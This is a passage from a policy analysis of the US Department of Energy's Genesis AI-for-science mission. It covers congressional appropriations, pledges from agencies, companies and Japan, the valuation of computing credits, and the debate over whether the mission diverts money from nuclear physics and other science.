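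The House committee likely dropped the $1.2 billion transfer to stay within its spending total. It recommended $62.5 billion for all the agencies in the bill, then subtracted about $4.0 billion in cancellations and other offsets to reach a net total of $58.5 billion. The $2.8 billion is probably among those offsets, in which case it helped the committee fund nuclear weapons, waterways and science without exceeding that total. Moving $1.2 billion of it to a new AI office would have required savings elsewhere. The committee also dropped the $3.5 billion transfer for power stations, which had nothing to do with AI, so its decision is weaker evidence of its view of Genesis than if it had dropped only the $1.2 billion.

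The Senate's reasons are harder to judge. A ceiling on Genesis work shows that senators accepted the mission but wanted to limit its cost, though they might or might not have accepted a larger sum from a different source.

Gil was pressing Congress for more money throughout this period. If members doubted the mission, he would need evidence that AI speeds up research, but if they doubted the office or its costing, a breakdown of the $1.2 billion would help him more. The House committee's request for details suggests that he should start with the breakdown, which DOE could produce in weeks.

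### What happens on 11 December

The continuing resolution funds DOE at fiscal 2026 levels until 11 December 2026, which covers 72 days, or about a fifth of the fiscal year. Wilkinson reported that members would return from their Thanksgiving break with less than two weeks to agree on a final law.

The stopgap provides nothing for the Office of AI and Quantum because it continues fiscal 2026 funding rates for 72 days, and the office's fiscal 2026 budget was zero. DOE can continue Genesis work in the Office of Science and the laboratories, but it must be careful about making long commitments. A manager who spends quickly in October, expecting an increase, may have to cut back in the spring if Congress keeps funding flat.

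Genesis also has less money than "flat funding" suggests, because the $150 million for scientific AI in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act expired the day before the stopgap period began. A continuing resolution extends yearly appropriations but does not renew one-time money from other laws. Unless Congress replaces the $150 million, DOE will start the mission's second year without one of the sources that funded its first.

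Congress has several ways to proceed, and they would affect the mission quite differently.

| What Congress does | Probable effect on Genesis |
|---|---|
| Passes a full-year law close to the Senate draft | Up to $467.8 million for Genesis work in three offices |
| Passes a full-year law close to the House bill | Support through a slightly larger Office of Science, with no separate Genesis total |
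| Passes another short stopgap | Fiscal 2026 funding levels for a few more weeks or months |
| Passes a stopgap for the rest of the year | Fiscal 2026 funding levels until 30 September 2027 |
| Passes nothing in time | A lapse in new funding, with some work continuing on money left from earlier years |

Of these, only a full-year law could include the $1.2 billion, and negotiators would have to add a sum that neither committee recommended, which is rare but possible. A final law near the Senate figure is more plausible, because the Senate committee has already proposed a specific amount for the mission and the House committee has said it supports the work.

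If Congress passed a stopgap for the whole year, as it did for fiscal 2025, the Senate's ceiling would probably disappear, because lawmakers usually don't write a new explanatory statement for such a law. DOE would have less new money but more freedom to decide how much of the Office of Science's budget to spend on Genesis. Gil might find that tolerable for a year, but scientists in other fields might not, because any growth in the mission would have to come from their share.

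A short extension into the new year would create another problem, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill it has not passed, including H.R. 9022, expires then. The committees could reuse their text, as they often do, but new members would take part in the decision, and Gil would have to repeat some of his demonstrations.

Even if Trump signed a full-year law on 11 December, DOE would have less than ten months of the fiscal year left. The department would still need to divide the money among its offices, run competitions and sign agreements with the winners. DOE took more than four months from opening its first Genesis competition to announcing the first winners. At that pace, a competition that opened in January would produce winners in May.

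### A law to establish the mission

In June, Gil asked for a bipartisan act, which would give Genesis a permanent place in law that yearly appropriations can't. He named no bill or sponsor in the remarks about Congress that Wilkinson reported in November, and the mission still depended on Trump's executive order.

Such an act would be an authorization, which the appropriations committees would not write. In the House, the science committee handles most legislation on DOE research. Gil therefore has to persuade two groups of members in each chamber, and persuading one does not commit the other.

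An authorization would mainly protect the mission from a change of president, because only Congress can repeal a law. It could also define the platform, divide responsibilities among DOE's offices, establish the Office of AI and Quantum, and set rules for companies that use government data. Laboratories and their partners would be more confident that the mission will exist in 2030, which matters when a computer takes years to plan and build.

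A law authorizing $1.2 billion a year for Genesis wouldn't guarantee the mission that budget. Authorizations often name a sum for each year, but Congress can appropriate less. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, for example, authorized about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal 2024, and Congress then appropriated about $9.1 billion. Genesis could also receive less than its authorized amount. A president could also leave the mission out of the yearly budget request, as Trump has done with programmes he wants to close.

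DOE can receive money for Genesis without a law specifically authorizing the mission. Existing law already lets DOE carry out research in computing, physics and the other fields involved, so Congress can fund the work through the Office of Science, as it has since the beginning. The lack of an authorization puts the mission's survival at risk after Trump leaves office, but both committees still provided $1.2 billion this year.

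Reporting requirements might be the most useful part of an act. Congress could require a copy of DOE's yearly report to the president and add what the House appropriators asked for, such as an estimate of total cost, a list of planned machines and the share of each that government scientists can use. It could also set the baseline year and formula that the doubling goal lacks.

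## Contributions from other agencies, companies and Japan

DOE can spend very little of the $8.5 billion announced for the Genesis Mission in its first year. About 15 federal agencies committed more than $5 billion, companies committed $2.5 billion, and DOE began a $1 billion partnership with Japan. Much of this is work that agencies were paying for anyway, or services that companies priced themselves. Members of Congress who doubt that the mission is short of money can still point to the total, which is seven times the $1.2 billion that both appropriations committees refused.

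### The agencies' $5 billion

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, announced the agencies' commitments on 22 July 2026. More than 15 agencies will contribute research awards, calls for proposals, datasets and research facilities, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Only the awards and calls for proposals give researchers money. Agencies can share datasets and laboratories they already own without spending much more. The announcement did not give each agency's amount or the number of years covered.

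Some agencies gave their own figures, and GovCon Wire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* (2026) includes several of them.

| Agency | Commitment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Department of War (Defense) | More than $200 million | Fiscal 2026 |
| Department of War (Defense) | More than $1.3 billion | Fiscal 2027 |
| National Science Foundation | $380 million for 20 automated laboratories | Not given |
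| National Science Foundation | More than $80 million for data infrastructure | Not given |
| National Science Foundation | Up to $100 million for AI-ready datasets | Not given |
| NASA | Two challenges, with no sum attached | Not given |

These sums come to about $2.06 billion, or two-fifths of the total. The White House may also have counted DOE's own first-year awards and grant competition, worth about $614 million. That would still leave roughly $2.3 billion unexplained.

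The largest item, $1.3 billion from the Department of War, was also one of the least certain. When the department said it was on track to commit the money in fiscal 2027, that fiscal year was ten weeks away and Congress had not finished the budget for it. About a quarter of the $5 billion was therefore planned spending that depended largely on future appropriations.

Some of the military money does involve a DOE laboratory. Mark Skinner of SSTI, a non-profit that follows science and technology policy, reported that the military would spend $30 million in fiscal 2026 on the Digital Biosecurity Forge, a supercomputing project with Lawrence Livermore, and a projected $150 million in fiscal 2027. If Livermore receives a good share of that, it can hire people and buy equipment, but it will have to use them for biosecurity rather than for research on fusion or crops.

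An agency can support Genesis by increasing its research budget, moving money from another project, or giving the Genesis name to something it had already planned. Only an increase adds to the country's total spending on science. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios told the House science committee the $5 billion would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies. He also said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. Most of the $5 billion is therefore probably existing money that agencies have moved or relabelled.

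### What NASA is contributing

NASA joined the mission on the day of the July announcement. *NASA Joins Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI-Driven Discovery* (Taveau, 2026) called the mission a national effort. NASA's main contribution is more than 150 petabytes of observations from telescopes, orbiters, landers and satellites, which NASA and DOE plan to search with AI for discoveries in fields from astrophysics to Earth science. NASA's other challenge concerns "space superiority", according to GovCon Wire.

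The data could be worth almost any amount, depending on the method. NASA has already paid to collect it, so the extra cost of letting DOE use it is close to zero, apart from the work of preparing it. Storing 150 petabytes with a commercial cloud company, at an assumed $20 per terabyte each month, would cost

150,000 × $20 × 12 = $36 million a year.

Collecting the data again would cost far more, since the James Webb Space Telescope alone cost about $10 billion. An official could defend any of these values, but none would give DOE money to spend.

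NASA pays for its archives and scientists from its own yearly appropriation. Jared Isaacman, its administrator, described the mission as a chance to build on data and expertise that the country had funded "for generations". The observations are clearly existing work. The AI analysis may be new, but no one can estimate its cost unless NASA says how many people it assigned and what they did before.

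Using NASA's data also requires computing power, as do several other agencies' contributions, and DOE usually supplies it. The Department of Veterans Affairs will contribute health records and genetic data, and DOE's supercomputers will train models on them. The health department will contribute data on childhood cancer for the same purpose. The White House assigned DOE's machines to three of the four health challenges it listed. These partnerships are sensible, but they increase demand for computers that Gil says are already too few. Some of the agencies' help could therefore increase the amount DOE needs from Congress.

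### The companies' $2.5 billion

In July 2026 DOE announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners, including computing, cloud services, access to AI models, expertise and some direct funding (Department of Energy, 2026). The companies' total rose to $2.4 billion in October, when the White House announced commitments from 11 companies. *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives* (Edwards, 2026) lists the pledges.

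| Company | Pledge |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion |
| AMD | $500 million |
| OpenAI | $200 million |
| Anthropic | $150 million |
| Google | $150 million |
| AMP | $100 million |
| Emerald AI | $100 million |
| Amazon Web Services, Armada, Crusoe and Micron | $50 million each |

Nearly two-thirds of the money comes from three chipmakers, Nvidia, AMD and Micron. The five largest donors pledged $2 billion in total, though news reports before the event credited them with the whole $2.4 billion.

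The July and October totals overlap. They add up to $3.2 billion, but Wilkinson reported that the combined figure was $2.5 billion by late November. The roughly $100 million above the October total could be July pledges from IBM, of $50 million in access to quantum computers over five years, and Microsoft, of $40 million in credits, since neither company is on the October list. If so, the October total already included nearly everything else pledged in July.

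The White House package that included the $2.4 billion had a headline value of more than $6 billion, but much of the rest has little to do with DOE. One example is the $1 billion that the state of Georgia, its universities and companies committed to scientific computing and training.

Nvidia's pledge is the largest and the hardest to assess. According to *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* (Constantin, 2026), the company will spread the $1 billion over five years and set that value itself. The money will support university research, quantum computing in the United States, and cloud companies that serve the government. Nvidia did not say how it would divide the money. Universities may benefit a great deal, but cloud companies are major buyers of Nvidia's chips, so some of the pledge could support the company's own sales.

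Anthropic committed $150 million over three years, or $50 million a year if spread evenly. According to Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026), the company was already giving researchers free use of its Claude models through a programme that began in May 2025, six months before Trump created the mission. The Genesis pledge could add to that programme or replace part of it. Amazon Web Services offered "up to" $50 million in cloud credits, so its final contribution may be smaller.

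### How companies put a price on computing

Companies give computing in several forms and price each one differently. They usually rent out chips by the hour. A thousand chips running for a year provide 8.76 million chip-hours, which would be worth about $26 million at an assumed price of $3 an hour. A customer who booked the full year in advance would normally pay less. Companies often sell access to a model for a monthly fee per user. At $30 a month, accounts for 20,000 scientists would be worth $7.2 million a year, even if half of them went unused.

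For heavier use, companies charge by the token, a unit of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. They set separate prices per million for the tokens a scientist sends and the tokens the model produces. A credit is a voucher for a dollar amount of these services.

Suppose a company gives a national laboratory 10 trillion tokens. The table shows what the gift is worth at different prices. The prices are invented for this example, but the size of the government discount is real.

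| How to value the gift | Price per million tokens | Value |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $10 | $100 million |
| Price after a 40 percent government discount | $6 | $60 million |
| Company's average cost, including chips and staff | $3 | $30 million |
| Cheaper model the laboratory would otherwise have used | $2 | $20 million |
| Company's extra cost if its chips would have been idle | $1 | $10 million |

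The company can announce a gift of tokens worth $100 million when those same tokens cost it $10 million and save the laboratory $20 million. But if its chips are fully booked, the gift costs it much more because it has to turn away paying customers.

The discount in the table is the 40 percent that Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to take off several products for government customers, according to Anthropic's *Partnerships*. A laboratory that could buy on those terms would pay $90 million for use that costs $150 million at list price. Anthropic did not say in that summary which price it used to value its Genesis pledge.

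If the price per token halves, a $1 million credit buys twice as many tokens, while a gift of a fixed number of tokens loses half its market value. Credits can also expire, and a laboratory that has no one to prepare its data may use only a fraction of them before they do. The unused credits are worth nothing to science, whatever value the company announced.

### The partnership with Japan

DOE and Japan launched their $1 billion partnership in early June 2026, which made Japan the first foreign country to take part in the mission. Axios called it an "information sharing partnership". Neither Axios nor GovCon Wire reported who would pay, how many years the sum covered, or how much of it was new funding.

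In most international science agreements, each government pays its own researchers and the two sides share results, data or time on equipment. If this agreement works that way, and the countries split the $1 billion equally over five years, each would spend $100 million a year. The American half would have to come from DOE's budget, so Congress would have to fund it. Even if Japan paid the entire $1 billion, it would probably spend most of it on Japanese laboratories and companies.

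The partnership could still save American scientists time if DOE doesn't have to repeat experiments done in Japan. But until the two governments publish the terms, a cautious estimate is that DOE can spend no Japanese money.

### The Genesis Mission Consortium

Most company contributions go through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which DOE set up in February 2026 (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The consortium grew out of looser agreements that DOE signed with 24 organisations in December 2025. These were memorandums of understanding, which usually state an intention to cooperate without committing either side to pay. The organisations included large firms such as AMD and Dell, smaller ones such as Radical AI, and XPRIZE, a non-profit that runs technology competitions (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration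 Agreements with 24 Organizations*).

By July the consortium included 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropies, along with the 17 national laboratories and five nuclear weapons sites. In November Gil said it had about 70 members. Wilkinson compared that figure with the roughly 40 outside members in July, which would mean growth of about 70 percent in four months. But if Gil was also counting the laboratories and weapons sites, the consortium had grown only from 63 to 70 members. Some of the new members may be universities, which DOE began to recruit in July.

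Members cooperate through working groups that bring together company engineers and laboratory scientists. The companies provide computing, models and staff time. Much of this should reach the teams that won grants, since DOE promised them AI models and software from industry partners, along with time on DOE supercomputers.

The companies get a lot in return. *White House Orders AI for Science*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the mission at its launch as a plan to share US data and resources with top AI companies. Scientific data of this quality is scarce, and a company that works with DOE's scientists will learn where its models fail on hard problems. Thousands of researchers will also get used to its products.

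Companies can take part in DOE's grants too. IBM leads one of the July projects, and Nvidia collaborates on October awards in quantum computing, fusion, accelerator design and microelectronics.

Trump's executive order left the rules for partners to the energy secretary. It required the secretary to write standard agreements for sharing data and models, vet outside users, and set strict security standards for anyone who uses federal datasets. The secretary also had to settle who owns and can license inventions, including those from experiments directed by AI (White House, 2025).

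Under existing law, universities, non-profits and small companies can usually keep the patents on inventions they make with federal grants, while the government keeps a free licence to use them. When a company and a national laboratory sign a joint research agreement, the company can negotiate an exclusive licence, and the two can keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years. These terms attract companies, but they could also keep useful data off a platform meant for sharing it.

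Conflicts of interest need more attention than ownership. Nvidia is a donor to the consortium, a supplier of DOE's new supercomputers and a partner on DOE-funded projects. If its engineers also help a working group choose technical standards, they could favour software that runs best on Nvidia's chips without doing anything improper. DOE said in December 2025 that anything its partners produced for Genesis would be "architecture-agnostic", meaning it should work on different makers' hardware. That is a good rule if DOE tests for it. DOE could also bar a company's staff from advising on purchases the company is bidding on, and publish each working group's members.

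### Whether partners could replace an appropriation

The best argument for relying on companies is speed. They have already built the data centres, while DOE would have to win an appropriation, order the chips and find the power. A team with credits can start work the same week and try several companies' models before DOE commits to buying any. Kratsios made a broader case for the October pledges, saying they would channel billions of dollars across American science.

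Constantin (2026) stated the objection in *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research*: "Credits are not capacity". The companies sell the same computing time to customers who pay commercial rates, and nobody had explained how they would reserve any for scientists. A laboratory with a large credit could have to wait behind those customers when demand was highest.

Dependence can also build up slowly. A research team that spends two years writing agents and tests for one company's model will find it expensive to switch when the credits end, and the company will know that when it sets the new price. Relations between the government and its partners can change much faster. The administration suspended Microsoft from a programme for sponsoring foreign staff for permanent residency on the morning of the October summit, where the company's chief executive was a guest of honour.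 The suspension had no direct effect on Genesis, but it shows the risk of making a ten-year programme depend on the goodwill of a few companies.

Contributions from partners are a poor substitute for congressional funding of staff. Federal law generally bars companies from supplementing federal employees' pay for their government work. Most scientists at the national laboratories work for contractors, so a company can pay for their time through a research agreement, but it will normally choose work that it wants done. Other agencies can also pay DOE for particular services. Neither arrangement is likely to fund the people who keep a shared login system running or clean up the data in a 30-year-old archive so that anyone can use it.

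Multi-year grants depend on Congress even when companies pay most of the cost. For Prometheus, the nuclear project, companies agreed to cover more than $200 million of the costs and put in another $30 million of capital, almost four times the $60 million federal award. But that award is "subject to appropriations", according to INL's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026). Companies have an obvious reason to invest in cheaper reactors but much less reason to pay for a search for rare particles, which a university team can't finish on computing credits alone.

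Partners can help most with computing. The 11 companies valued their contributions at $2.4 billion, which would come to $480 million to $800 million a year if spread evenly over three to five years. If that value reflects list prices, a 40 percent discount would reduce it to $288 million to $480 million a year. Not all of it will go to DOE's scientists, but even half would be a large addition to the mission's computing. Congress could fairly deduct from DOE's request the value of any contributed computing that the department would otherwise have had to rent. It should deduct very little from the $271 million to $425 million that next year's research grants could cost, because most of that money pays for people and experiments.

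## The dispute over whether Genesis takes money from other science

Computing credits can't pay most of the costs of a research grant, so the Department of Energy (DOE) has funded Genesis grants mainly from its regular budget. In spring 2026, groups representing nuclear physicists and biophysicists complained that this left less money for other research. In the interview that Zhang published on 20 November 2026, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis.

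The argument is confusing because people use "diverting" for three different things, and each can be true without the others.

| Claim | What would prove it |
|---|---|
| DOE moved money from an existing programme to Genesis | A spending plan that gives the programme less than Congress intended and Genesis the difference |
| DOE put AI first when it awarded new grants from a flat budget | Award totals and success rates for AI and other proposals, before and after the mission began |
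| The administration sought cuts to other science while seeking more for AI | The president's budget request |

The Federation of American Scientists' *One Year into the Trump Administration* gives strong evidence that DOE moved money in a case unrelated to Genesis. Congress specifies in an explanatory statement how much each of DOE's clean-energy programmes should get. More than three-quarters of the way through fiscal 2025, DOE released a spending plan that shifted over $1 billion away from the core programmes, against those instructions. DOE has therefore been willing to override Congress's division of its budget, though this doesn't show that it did so for Genesis.

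### Where the reports came from

The earliest fears were about DOE's organisation. In late 2025, observers told the science journalist Adrian Cho that changes at the department could shrink the Office of Science and leave it with whatever research did not fit elsewhere. "We can't abandon the rest of science," one said. The Office of Science had not shrunk in this way by April 2026, when AIP reported that DOE had announced no plans to move the office's programmes into its new offices for AI and fusion. AIP also reported that a reorganisation in March had merged the high energy physics and nuclear physics offices but left the fusion programme where it was, despite rumours that DOE would move it.

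Nuclear physicists made a more specific complaint that month. The leaders of their professional society wrote to the congressional energy and water subcommittee that researchers had recently learned to expect cuts of a third in most nuclear physics research budgets for fiscal 2026. On 31 March they opened the letter for signatures as a petition, the Division of Nuclear Physics' *Support for research in nuclear physics*, which more than 800 people signed.

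In their letter, the physicists gave two causes: DOE's interpretation of an instruction from Congress to prioritize running nuclear physics facilities, and "the lack of dedicated appropriations for the Genesis mission". They also said they were excited to use AI. Their complaint supports part of Gil's case, because a separate appropriation for Genesis would reduce the pressure on their grants.

A second claim was that DOE would redirect to Genesis about 10 percent of existing research budgets across the whole Office of Science. The Biophysical Society's *BPS in the Beltway* (2026) told members this in late April. Two weeks earlier, *The DOE Is Going All-In on AI* (Almeida, 2026) had reported the same percentage on the blog of a company that sells grant-writing software. Neither cited a DOE document, so they may have been repeating a single source.

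The 10 percent figure can at least be checked against the size of the Genesis competition, for which DOE offered $293.76 million. The Biophysical Society was referring to research budgets, which exclude the cost of building and running large facilities. If a 10 percent contribution from those budgets had paid for the entire competition, they would total about $2.9 billion, or 35 percent of the office's spending. Ten percent of the office's whole budget would be about $840 million, nearly three times what DOE offered.

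That share is believable. Research takes 35 percent of the budget in high energy physics and 23 percent in nuclear physics, according to *High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP)* (Rameika, 2026), a talk by the head of the merged office. The true contribution may have been lower than 10 percent, since five DOE offices outside the Office of Science also took part in the competition and some of the money came from earlier years' budgets.

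### What happened to nuclear physics

Nuclear physics is the best field for testing the complaint because DOE officials have published a breakdown of its budget. Congress gave the programme $866 million for fiscal 2026. According to the division's letter, that was 5 percent more than the year before and a record. *DOE Office of High Energy & Nuclear Physics Report* (Stephenson, 2026) gives DOE's estimate of how it would divide the money.

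| Use | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Running facilities | $481.4 million | 56 percent |
| Research | $209.9 million | 24 percent |
| Construction and equipment projects | $175.0 million | 20 percent |

These three amounts add up to the programme's full budget, so on this estimate DOE did not move money from nuclear physics into a separate Genesis account. Any contribution to Genesis probably came out of the $209.9 million for research, where AI projects compete with ordinary grants. If "diverting" means removing money from a programme, the estimate supports Gil. But a physicist who loses a grant so that DOE can fund an AI project in the same field would reasonably call that diverting too.

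DOE can usually move money between projects within a programme without a new law, so it could have reduced ordinary grants to fund Genesis without breaking any rule.

The research budget shrank, but Genesis was probably not the main reason. Almeida put research grant funding at roughly $196 million, down 18 percent from the year before. That total is close to Stephenson's estimate, which includes about $10 million for small-business research and programme support, but the 18 percent cut is unconfirmed. If the cut is right, the research budget fell by about $43 million, from about $239 million.

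The programme's total budget rose by about $41 million in the same year, so facilities and construction must have gained about $84 million. A 10 percent contribution to Genesis from the remaining $196 million would be about $20 million. On these figures, Genesis accounts for a little under a third of what ordinary research lost, and facilities and construction account for the rest.

Facilities cost a lot even after they close. Gil shut down the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven on 6 February 2026, but DOE still pays for scientists to analyse its data and for parts of the machine used for other work. Brookhaven is building a successor, the Electron-Ion Collider, at an estimated cost of $1.7 billion to $2.8 billion.

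### How a small contribution can end many grants

A $20 million cut would take about 2 percent of the nuclear physics budget, but it could still do serious harm. DOE awards multi-year grants and normally honours those already running, so any cut falls on groups whose grants are ending.

Suppose that every grant lasts three years and that a third of them end each year. With last year's research budget of $239 million, the sums would work out like this:

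| | Without Genesis | With a 10 percent contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Money for research grants | $196 million | $176 million |
| Cost of grants still running | $159 million | $159 million |
| Left for renewals | $37 million | $17 million |
| Cost of renewing every expiring grant | $80 million | $80 million |
| Share DOE could renew | 46 percent | 21 percent |

The contribution cuts the money for renewals by more than half, though this is a rough estimate because real grants differ in size and length. Almeida reported that physicists expected worse, with no money at all to renew the third of ordinary grants due to expire. The division's letter warned that more than a third of university research groups would lose their funding.

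These losses would be hard to reverse. University groups train graduate students and supply many of the people who run experiments around the clock. The physicists said the facilities "cannot run without us". If a group breaks up, its students finish elsewhere or leave the field, and a larger budget two years later won't bring the same team back.

Genesis also depends on such groups. An AI model of the atomic nucleus is trained on measurements that nuclear physicists make and interpret. Almeida warned that if DOE cut this research too far, the Genesis platform would rely on old data. Archives such as Brookhaven's hold far more data than anyone has used for AI, so a shortage is unlikely in the first few years, but it is a real risk in a programme that should last ten years.

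### Money that returns to the same field

According to the Biophysical Society, DOE officials pointed out that some of the money programmes give to Genesis comes back as Genesis grants. A field's net loss is therefore its contribution minus the Genesis money its researchers win. The Office of Science's page for the call lists seven of its programmes as taking part in the competition, from computing to isotope production.

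Nuclear physicists probably recovered less from Genesis than they gave, unless they did well outside the two challenges their programme was aiming at. Stephenson said these were the challenges on the basic laws of physics and on particle accelerators. Nuclear physicists would need 27 to 40 Phase I grants to win back $20 million. In July, DOE chose 278 projects across 21 topics, an average of about 13 per topic, or 26 for two. Researchers in high energy physics were competing for the same two topics.

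A Genesis grant is not a direct replacement for an ordinary grant. Phase I lasts nine months, too short to fund a student's whole doctorate, and applicants had only about six weeks to prepare. A theorist who works with pencil and paper, or a team in the fourth year of a slow measurement, may have no use of AI to propose.

DOE could settle much of the argument by publishing a table that shows, for each programme, how much money it contributed to Genesis, how much Genesis money researchers in its field won, how many ordinary grants came up for renewal, and how many of those were renewed. The figures should be easy to produce because programme managers need them to run their budgets.

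### Whether AI came first for new grants

The claim that DOE favoured AI in its new grants needs less evidence than the claim that it moved money from existing programmes, because DOE could favour AI without cutting any of them. For example, a manager with $20 million for new work could choose AI projects.

Genesis accounted for a large part of DOE's new spending, and IFP found that some of its money came from the laboratories' discretionary funds. When a laboratory director uses those funds for Genesis, another project at the same laboratory doesn't get them, but the director is choosing priorities rather than transferring money from one programme to another.

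But DOE had planned parts of the December 2025 round before Genesis existed, so some of this AI work would have gone ahead anyway. Counting the whole $320 million as a loss to other science would exaggerate the change.

DOE also kept other funding routes open. Stephenson listed four funding calls for nuclear physicists in fiscal 2026: the general call that accepts proposals in any of the office's fields, one for early-career researchers, one for states that receive little federal research money, and Genesis. The general call matters most to a scientist who doesn't use AI. But a call can stay open with very little money to award, so applicants can't infer much about their chances from the fact that it's open.

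E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* called the July funding one of the clearest signs of an effort to steer research dollars towards AI. That seems right about the subject of the research. The article also described a shift from universities to individual researchers. That description does not fit the Genesis awards well, because universities lead most of the July projects and DOE required applicants to work in teams.

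DOE probably did put AI ahead of ordinary renewals in nuclear physics. The Biophysical Society said that funding for new and renewed grants had also fallen in some other programmes, which it did not name. Success rates for ordinary grants in fiscal 2025 and 2026 would show whether DOE did the same across the Office of Science. For a fair comparison, DOE would have to separate the effect of Genesis from that of rising facility costs, which the society also blamed.

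### The cuts the administration requested

In its fiscal 2027 budget request, the administration sought less money for most other science, with large cuts at both DOE and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal agency for basic research at universities.

| | Fiscal 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE Office of Science | $8.250 billion | $7.139 billion | −13 percent |
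| National Science Foundation | About $8.8 billion | About $4.0 billion | −55 percent |
| Nuclear physics, all spending | $866 million | $791 million | −9 percent |
| Nuclear physics, research only | $210 million | $148 million | −30 percent |

The last two rows, which come from Stephenson's figures, show how the cuts would fall within nuclear physics. Research receives only 24 percent of the field's money but would take 83 percent of the reduction. The administration wanted to run the field's facilities at about 90 percent of their full level and spend $200 million on the Electron-Ion Collider, which left little besides research to cut.

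AIP reported that the request would reduce funding for Biological and Environmental Research by 54 percent, the deepest cut in the Office of Science, and for that programme's modelling of the Earth's climate and other natural systems by 76 percent. The same programme supports the Genesis projects on clouds and atmospheric turbulence, so DOE was paying for AI methods in a field where it wanted to remove most of the conventional modelling. AI models of the atmosphere are usually trained on results from conventional models as well as on observations, so the two plans don't fit together well.

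Basic Energy Sciences, which covers chemistry and materials, would lose 20 percent. DOE also said it would "reassess" the place of ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, in its fusion strategy. The White House, which complained that ITER was over budget, wanted to spend the savings on domestic fusion technology. That choice has more to do with ITER's delays than with AI, so Genesis is not to blame for every cut in the request.

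The requested cut to the Office of Science, $1.11 billion, is close to the $1.2 billion that the administration wanted for its AI and quantum office. The money for the new office would have come from unspent infrastructure funds, so the similar amounts are evidence of the administration's priorities but not of a transfer between the two offices.

The link between Genesis and the NSF cut is weaker still. NSF is a separate agency, and Congress funds it through a different spending bill. The proposed $4.8 billion cut to NSF is also about 16 times the size of DOE's Genesis competition. NSF contributes to the mission from its own budget, and its commitments with stated amounts total about $560 million. Paying all of that in one year would take about 6 percent of NSF's current budget, or 14 percent of the budget the administration requested. If NSF kept its AI commitments under the smaller budget,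 it would have to cut other research more deeply than the overall cut suggests.

The House committee instead recommended a small increase for the Office of Science. According to AIP, it also asked DOE for a briefing on how much the department expects to spend on Genesis in future. The briefing could reveal trade-offs before DOE makes them.

The Senate committee's proposed ceiling of about $467.8 million would limit how much other scientists could lose to Genesis in a single year. A separate appropriation would protect them better, because neither side would then have to fund its work from the other's budget.

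### Two starting points for the same budget

Public accounts disagree about the size of the proposed cut to the Office of Science because they start from different totals for fiscal 2026.

| | Starting from $8.250 billion | Starting from $8.400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| President's request, $7.139 billion | Down $1.111 billion (13 percent) | Down $1.261 billion (15 percent) |
| House committee, $8.525 billion | Up $275 million (3.3 percent) | Up $125 million (1.5 percent) |

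The lower starting point is the new money Congress appropriated to the office. The higher one is the House committee's "program level", which counts all the money available for the work. The Energy Sciences Coalition, which represents scientists in universities, companies and national laboratories, also used the higher figure when it urged Congress to reject a $1.261 billion cut and provide $9.5 billion.

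The missing $150 million is most likely money that Congress moved from the 2021 infrastructure law to the Office of Science. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Congress Cuts Dept of Energy Dollars, Shifts IIJA Funding* mentions repurposed infrastructure funds in its account of the office's fiscal 2026 budget. The $150 million that the One Big Beautiful Bill Act provided for scientific AI is a separate sum.

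The higher total, which includes repurposed money, better reflects what scientists will notice, because a laboratory can spend that money as easily as new money. By that measure, the House bill would raise the Office of Science's budget by only 1.5 percent. If prices rose by 3 percent, the office could afford slightly less research than the year before, and it would have to cut other work to expand Genesis. The lower total is the right one for comparing how much new money Congress appropriates each year.

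### Ramzanali's case for broad research

Asad Ramzanali, who was chief of staff of the White House science office under President Joe Biden, told Liu that the $300 million competition was "a good thing to do", but he worried that it came alongside a proposed 55 percent cut to NSF. He thinks Genesis belongs in a larger research portfolio and can't replace the rest of it.

Ramzanali's argument relies partly on NSF's history. The agency spent decades funding the research behind what people now call AI, much of it before anyone could say what it would be useful for. A programme that starts from a list of national challenges is less likely to support work like that. He also expects future advances to come both from AI researchers and from biologists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists who use AI in new ways. "It's not a competition," he said of DOE and NSF. "We should do each of those things."

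NSF answered that its work complements DOE's and that the two agencies coordinate, including on education and training. It called Genesis essential to American leadership in AI, along with the National AI Research Resource, an NSF-led project that gives researchers access to computing and data. NSF thus accepted Ramzanali's main point, that the country needs both agencies, but did not explain how it could do its share with less than half its budget.

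Gil offered a fuller defence of the cuts in April, when he argued that AI was making research more efficient. The mission's own goal provides a way to test that argument. If NSF's budget fell from $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion and its researchers became twice as productive overnight, they would still produce 9 percent less than before:

(4.0 / 8.8) × 2 ≈ 0.91.

Genesis aims to double productivity over ten years. At that pace, NSF-funded research would take more than 11 years to return to its present output, while the Office of Science could make up for its smaller cut in about two years. Gil's defence is therefore much more plausible for his own department than for NSF.

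There is some evidence that universities are already short of money, but not all of it concerns these cuts. Eric Yu, an AI researcher at the University of North Carolina, told Liu that his department had limited its recruitment to three graduate researchers because it lacked funds. That limit began in 2024, before Trump returned to office and before the mission existed, so it isn't evidence that Genesis made things worse.

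The Energy Sciences Coalition (2026) takes a position close to Ramzanali's. In a September letter about the fiscal 2028 budget, it asked the administration to request at least $10 billion for the Office of Science. The increase would include $400 million for basic research and $600 million for Genesis, quantum computing, fusion and other national missions. The coalition called research in the physical sciences and other core fields its top recommendation, even though it sought more money for the missions. Its members would receive much of the money, so it has an interest in asking for both. But the letter suggests that many scientists would welcome Genesis if it came with enough money for everything else.

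### Girishankar's case about public spending

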